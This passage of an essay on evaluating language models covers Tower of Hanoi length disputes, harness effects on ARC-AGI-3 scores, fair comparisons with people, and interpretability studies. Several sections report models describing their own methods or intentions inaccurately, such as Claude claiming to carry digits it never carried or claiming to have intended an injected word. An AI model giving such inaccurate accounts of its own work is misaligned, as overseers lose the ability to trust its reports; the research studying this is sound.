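| 5 | 31 | 97% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero | 327,670 |

Scores can therefore collapse even when single moves remain as reliable as before, but a constant error rate does not fit the results well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, which suggests an error rate of at least one in 50 moves. At that rate it would have solved only about 53 per cent of 5-disc puzzles, yet it solved nearly all of them. Either its moves became less reliable as the number of discs rose, or it solved the small puzzles in another way, perhaps by reproducing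 solutions from its training text.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiment had tested how much a model would write. He asked several models for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 discs. He reported "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, but said he had run too few trials for a reliable estimate. He also pointed out that some models stop on purpose, citing one that wrote that it would not continue because the list was getting too long.

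Lawsen also objected to a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, but the models still lost marks for not solving it.

Claude Opus, a language model, wrote most of Lawsen's comment, and according to The Decoder, Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited this when he defended the Apple study in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the comment did contain a correct objection, and in a revised version of the study, Shojaee and colleagues removed the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs.

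They did not accept that length explained the other failures. With 10 discs, the first mistake usually came within about 100 moves, long before the model could run out of room. A model limited only by length would have written correct moves until it stopped. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that no answer reached its limit of 30,000 tokens, and that the limit was not the main cause of failure. Models also failed the actors-and-agents puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

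Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether models failed because they normally choose each token partly at random. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it solved none of the 8-disc puzzles. With the usual randomness, it solved 18.2 per cent of them and none of the 9-disc puzzles.

Lawsen's program is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem, because a model could write it from memory. To move $n$ discs, the program moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, moves the largest disc, and then moves the others back on top of it. This takes a few lines of code for any number of discs, and is a standard exercise that probably appears many times in the models' training text.

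The most informative result is that performance did not improve when Shojaee and colleagues put the method in the prompt. If the models had failed because they could not find the method, this should have helped a great deal. The result is consistent with Lawsen's claim that the models already knew the method, but it also indicates that they could not carry it out reliably.

The two sides disagree less about the results than about what reasoning includes. If reasoning means only finding a method, writing out a thousand moves is an auxiliary demand. If it also includes following a method accurately for a long time, writing out the moves tests the ability itself. Someone who wants a model to run a long job unsupervised has good reason to care whether it can do this.

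Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a model by itself when chatbots come with tools such as a code interpreter. Shojaee and colleagues compare letting a model use such tools to letting students use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the students understand.

Later experiments kept the puzzle the same but varied how much the model had to write at once. *LEAD* (2026) supplied the best strategy and had the model write every move in one long text, restart repeatedly from the current position, or see only the current position and write a single move. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) similarly divided the puzzle into stages for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These comparisons are better than one between a list of moves and a program, because the model has to make legal moves in every condition. If it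 moves correctly from each position but goes wrong in a long list, it can apply the rule but loses track over a long text.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model writing all the moves in a single list would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing correctly. The error-free solution came from MAKER, a system that uses language models, so it does not show that any one model is that reliable by itself.

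### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests of general intelligence. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A model can only play through a harness, which is software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of its earlier work.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* attributed the poor scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with this harness, and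 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found a similar effect with the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra preserve the private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

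| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize treats Astra's Standard score, 62.7 per cent at best, as the one to compare with other companies' models, because all the models use the same interface. The 99.9 per cent score indicates how well Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

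The same interface may make different demands on different models. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning, so deleting it may hurt their performance more than that of a model that writes its working in visible notes. Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, perhaps because it wrote more useful notes when it had no private reasoning to lose.

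The Provider Adapter probably did not supply Astra's ability to work out the games, because it gave the model better access to its own earlier work but no information about the rules. By contrast, in a test that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness built by hand and scored 97.1 per cent on a game its builders knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. Much of that success evidently came from the people who built the harness.

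### Fair comparisons with people

Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers comparing people with machines should separate performance from competence. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises him as saying that scores can mislead because people and machines take the same test under different conditions.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think researchers readily suspect that a model's good score came from a trick, but seldom ask whether something irrelevant to the skill caused a bad one. They call this omission auxiliary oversight. They also warn against dismissing a model's success just because its method differs from people's. A model can add if it has a general method, even one no human uses, but not in any useful sense if it has only memorised a table of sums.

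One of their examples concerns sentences with several nested clauses, in which a verb has to agree with a distant noun. People had done better than models on these sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Fairness is harder to judge with letter puzzles. For example, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Models did well on puzzles like this, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that they did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting along the new alphabet, which models do badly.

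The models may have relied on familiar sequences in the normal alphabet, or they may be able to solve the analogies but have trouble counting through the scrambled one. Asking a model which letter comes two places after N in the scrambled alphabet, with no analogy to solve, would test the counting directly. If the model finds the letter but still fails the puzzle, counting does not explain the failure. D.F.'s experimenters used this kind of control when they asked her to show a named width.

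Researchers need similar care when deciding whether ARC-AGI-3 treats models and people alike. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who had no scratch pad or code interpreter. So when Astra could write and run its own programs in a separate test, ARC Prize attributed the result to the model and its tools together. But the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and in that respect the Provider Adapter gives Astra conditions closer to theirs than the Standard harness does. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

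### Where the comparison with patients fails

Neuropsychologists judge a patient's dissociation against healthy people's scores, but there is no healthy population of language models. A drop from 89 items to 19 would resemble a dissociation if other models scored equally well with both separators, but not if section signs were harder for all of them. In Dai and Fan's comparison of 16 models, at most 18 per cent of the variation came from particular models doing unusually well or badly with particular symbols, and that figure includes random variation between tests.

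The unevenness also has a different cause in models than in D.F. She could see shapes before her accident, and the location of her brain damage is evidence about what she lost. A model that fails a grammar question has usually not lost an ability. Its training may never have given it the ability to answer such questions, or may not have connected that ability to what it learned about sentences.

Most of these tests also lack D.F.'s contrast between action and report. A list of moves and a program are both written answers to a request. Measuring sentence probabilities requires no answer from the model, and Hu and Frank compare it to timing a person's reaction to a word.

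GPT-5.6 Sol's trouble with the official harness looks most like amnesia, since the model kept losing the reasoning behind its moves. But the harness caused the loss, and OpenAI could reverse it by changing a setting, whereas no change to a test could restore what H.M. had lost.

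## Language models that do a task and misdescribe how

When asked how it reached an answer, a language model will usually produce a clear explanation. Researchers have begun to compare these explanations with what happened inside the model.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

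The model had run two processes in parallel. One roughly estimated the sum as near 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results.

A simplified version of the method is to take the number ending in 5 closest to the estimate. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. This works whenever the estimate is wrong by less than 5. It needs no carrying, because the estimate approximates the full sum. The model's explanation was partly right, since 6 and 9 did determine the last digit, but the model had not carried a 1 or added a column of tens.

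Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1. Its method of adding developed as training adjusted its parameters, and nothing required that method to match the explanations.

### How the researchers traced the steps

A single unit in a language model usually contributes to many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that uses 30 million "features" to imitate the original. Ideally, each feature is active for one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, then removed those with little influence to get a readable map of the steps.

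The map describes the replacement, so the researchers tested the map by changing features in the original model. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal's 36th volume, counting from 1959. When the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds two 9s, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

Anthropic's researchers also suppressed the features for "ends in 6" in the original sum, and the model answered 98. This doesn't rule out carrying, because adding 39 and 59 in columns also gives 98. The stronger evidence against carrying is that the rough estimate hardly changed when they suppressed the last-digit features, because in column addition the tens depend on whether the last digits produce a carry. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same pattern would suggest 92, so the map is incomplete.

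Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The replacement model copies the original imperfectly, and it does not explain why the original draws on some earlier words and not others. The experiment is good evidence that the two processes exist and affect the answer, but weak evidence about how often models misdescribe their methods.

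The model may also have treated "how did you get that?" as a request to justify the answer. A pupil who had guessed 95 might show the same working to prove it was right. But the model's reply included "I added" and "carried", so someone who took it literally would form a false belief about the method.

### When a description depends on what it describes

A newer model might describe the rough-estimate method correctly because it has read about this experiment. Its answer would then be poor evidence that it can report on its own processing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore requires that a description be accurate and also depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description.

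Lindsey adds that this influence must not pass through the model's own earlier words. A model that infers from its strange replies that something is wrong has done only what an outside observer could do. Finally, the model must somehow register the state before describing it. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" merely because that word has become likely. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence on this condition.

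### Describing a trained habit

Models can sometimes describe behaviour that nobody has described to them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* that Jan Betley and others found this in 2025 by giving models extra training on examples of a behaviour. In one case, the models learned to prefer a chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. They could then describe this preference, although they had not been trained to do so.

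Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the work with freely available models, changing only one layer of each (one of the successive stages in which a model processes text). They asked the models short questions, such as whether they preferred risk or safety, and counted the answers that were consistent with the training.

| What the training taught | Answers that fitted it |
|---|---|
| Making risky choices | 100% |
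| Writing insecure computer code | 85% |
| Getting a user to say "ring" | 66% |
| Getting a user to say "spring" | 56% |

Adding a single fixed pattern to a model's internal activity produced similar results. The pattern for risk did little for questions about code, and the pattern for code did little for questions about risk, with only 10 to 22 per cent of answers fitting. The models therefore seem to have learned separate self-descriptions, not a general ability to observe themselves. A model may even answer "risk" only because its training made both risky options and words about risk more likely. Its answer would then depend on the training, but the model need not have registered anything about its own choices.

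*Looking Inward* (2024) found that, after training, models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. If the data had been the only source of their predictions, the other models should have done as well. When researchers changed the models' behaviour, the models' predictions changed too.

These studies asked models what they tend to do, while Claude was asked how it had done a calculation. A swimmer may know that she always drifts left without knowing which part of her stroke causes it. Evidence that models can describe their habits therefore only weakly supports their explanations of how they did a calculation.

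### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey tested a model's reports about its current state by changing that state. He recorded the model's activity as it read text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a comparison text to get a pattern for "all caps". He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

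Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed an injected thought and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time, with the injection at the best layer and strength. Lindsey could check only those two parts of their reports. Claude also called the thought "overly intense", which may have been an embellishment.

A detection rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. VentureBeat reports that in this study some model variants trained not to refuse requests often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, later found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts.

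A model's reports about its internal states can be unreliable even if it never raises a false alarm. Suppose an experimenter injects a concept in 100 of 200 trials, and the model detects 20 of the injections. All 20 of its positive reports are right, but 80 of its 180 negative reports are wrong. If it also raised false alarms on 10 of the 100 trials without an injection, 10 of its 30 positive reports would be wrong too.

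The wording of the request affects these rates, as it did for amnesic patients completing word stems. In *Latent Introspection*, a model denied that anything had been injected, although researchers could read a clear signal of the injection inside it. The signal weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how models might introspect, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 per cent. A model may therefore deny an injection because the signal did not reach its answer.

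A model's report can also be only partly correct. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiments with large, freely available models. The models could often tell that something unusual had happened but could not reliably say what. They tended to name something common and concrete, such as an apple.

Lindsey also tested Claude's reports of its intentions. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it did not belong. When asked about the word, Claude called it an accident. When he repeated the test but first added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's earlier internal activity, Claude said it had intended the word. So its answer depended on that earlier activity, as the second condition requires. But Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention, so Claude was wrong to say it had intended the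 word.

### What a model can put into words

Some processing may be easier for a model to report than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the patterns of activity that make a model ready to say a particular word, either immediately or later. At each layer they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

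where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the corresponding list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second. Averaging over 1,000 texts picks out activity that generally makes a word more likely, whatever the context. The researchers call the result the Jacobian lens.

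To test whether these patterns affect what the model reports, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model said it. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "rugby".

The reportable part of a concept made up only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in the activity that represented the concept. But swapping this part for the corresponding part of another concept put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5 per cent, even though the researchers made the two changes equally strong.

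In the experiment most relevant to misdescription, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped the lens patterns for "Spanish" and "French" while it processed a question about the passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
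| Say whether a Spanish passage switches language (a French sentence had been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The model could use a passage's language correctly while naming the wrong language. Swapping the patterns also changed which author it chose, so the model used those patterns for reasoning as well as for naming the language.

A second test used line lengths. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked for a line's length, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens. Exchanging numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke lines.

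This looks like D.F.'s ability to use a width that she cannot report, but before the researchers interfered, the model could report the length, and it did both tasks correctly on nearly every trial. The experiment shows that changing the reportable patterns can disrupt a report but leave the skill intact. To test whether the skill can fail while the report stays correct, researchers would need to change the activity that controls the line breaks and see whether the reported length stayed the same.

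Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active lens patterns across a range of layers. The model still classified texts and answered simple factual questions, but its accuracy on problems with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. It did better at mathematics when it could write out its steps, perhaps because the written text then held what it would otherwise have had to keep in its internal activity.

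They call processing "automatic" when it does not need the lens patterns, and suggest that the term could be defined this way for language models. Like the definition of "nondeclarative memory", this one risks being circular. If a task counts as automatic because the model can still do it when the patterns are suppressed, that result cannot confirm that automatic tasks do not need the patterns. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it may miss some content that the model can report.

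The lens showed some intermediate results of a longer sum in Claude Opus 4.5, in the order the calculation needed them, so the rough estimate in Claude's addition of 36 and 59 may have been within reach of the patterns it uses for reports. Combining experiments on different models can't settle this. A direct test would apply the lens while a model both adds the numbers and explains how.

The study's idea of a "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in the human brain, but the study leaves open whether models have experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison from a neuroscience perspective. They exchanged views with Jack Lindsey before publication, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions.

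### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Claude added correctly but described its method wrongly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite failure, in which a model describes a concept correctly and then misapplies it. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then completed a poem with words that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognized that they did not rhyme.

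The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. They call the failure rate on these tasks the potemkin rate, after the sham Potemkin villages.

The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is easy to misread, because the researchers doubled the error rate on classification so that guessing would score 1. If $e$ is the proportion of wrong answers and $p$ the potemkin rate, then

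$$p = 2e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{0.55}{2} = 0.275$$

The models therefore classified about 72 per cent of examples correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The other two figures are ordinary error rates. Models also varied a good deal, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23 per cent of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62 per cent.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that these failures matter because a person who can define a concept can also use it. They treat this as true by definition and do not report people's scores on the same tasks. But a student can memorise the definition of the sunk cost fallacy and still miss an example of it in a long story. As with patients, we need healthy people's scores to know how large a gap between defining and using a concept is abnormal. Some of the psychology examples also came from Reddit posts about personal disputes,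 where careful readers might disagree.

Generating an example may also require more than understanding. A model that writes a poem has to satisfy the rhyme scheme and other constraints at once, so its failure could partly reflect the kind of test format effect that Hu and Frank studied. This explanation is weaker for GPT-4o's poem, which needed only a rhyming word. All seven models are older systems, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes.

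The addition and definition results do not form a double dissociation, even though they go in opposite directions, because they come from different tasks and involve different kinds of description. Claude described its own method, while the other models described a public concept whose definition they could have learned from a dictionary.

### How the patients differ

Healthy people are often unable to report their own processing, for example when they ride a bicycle, so Claude's mistaken report of its own is weak evidence of a deficit like D.F.'s. D.F.'s failed reports were about an object in front of her. A closer parallel would be a model that used the numbers 36 and 59 correctly but could not say what they were.

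The patients' poor reports are also evidence of what they lost through brain damage, whereas Claude probably never had an accurate description of how it adds numbers.

Patients often say that they do not know or remember, which gives the listener a reason not to rely on their reports. But they can also give wrong explanations, as H.M. did when he described his card sorting or said that he always chose the object on the opposite side. He still had some experience of the task to draw on, however little he remembered. A language model can compose a convincing account from human explanations in its training text, whether or not it matches what the model did.

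Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer questions by default, and that familiar names suppress these features. The model declined to name the sport played by Michael Batkin, an invented person. But it answered wrongly when asked to name a paper by a particular researcher, apparently because it recognized the name and wrongly treated that as a sign that it could name one. If a model's explanations of its methods work similarly, a familiar kind of sum might prompt a familiar explanation, but nobody has shown that this happened with 36 + 59.

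### Self-description as evidence of ability

Asking a model whether it can do a task is a poor substitute for testing it. Claude could add even though it described its method wrongly, and GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme correctly and still fail to complete a rhyme. A tester should therefore set several versions of the task, including some that are unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data.

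A model's account of itself deserves more weight when researchers have shown that the account changes with the thing it describes, but the evidence has to concern the same kind of report. A model that reliably reports a preference for risk may still be unreliable about how it adds, since even the reports on risk and insecure code seem to depend on separate patterns.

Testers who cannot see a model's internal activity can still check its explanation against the mistakes it makes. A model that adds in columns should sometimes forget to carry, which makes the answer too low. A model that makes a rough estimate could get an answer that is too high or too low, even when there is nothing to carry. If the sums are hard enough to cause many mistakes, the pattern of errors would help to show which method the model uses.
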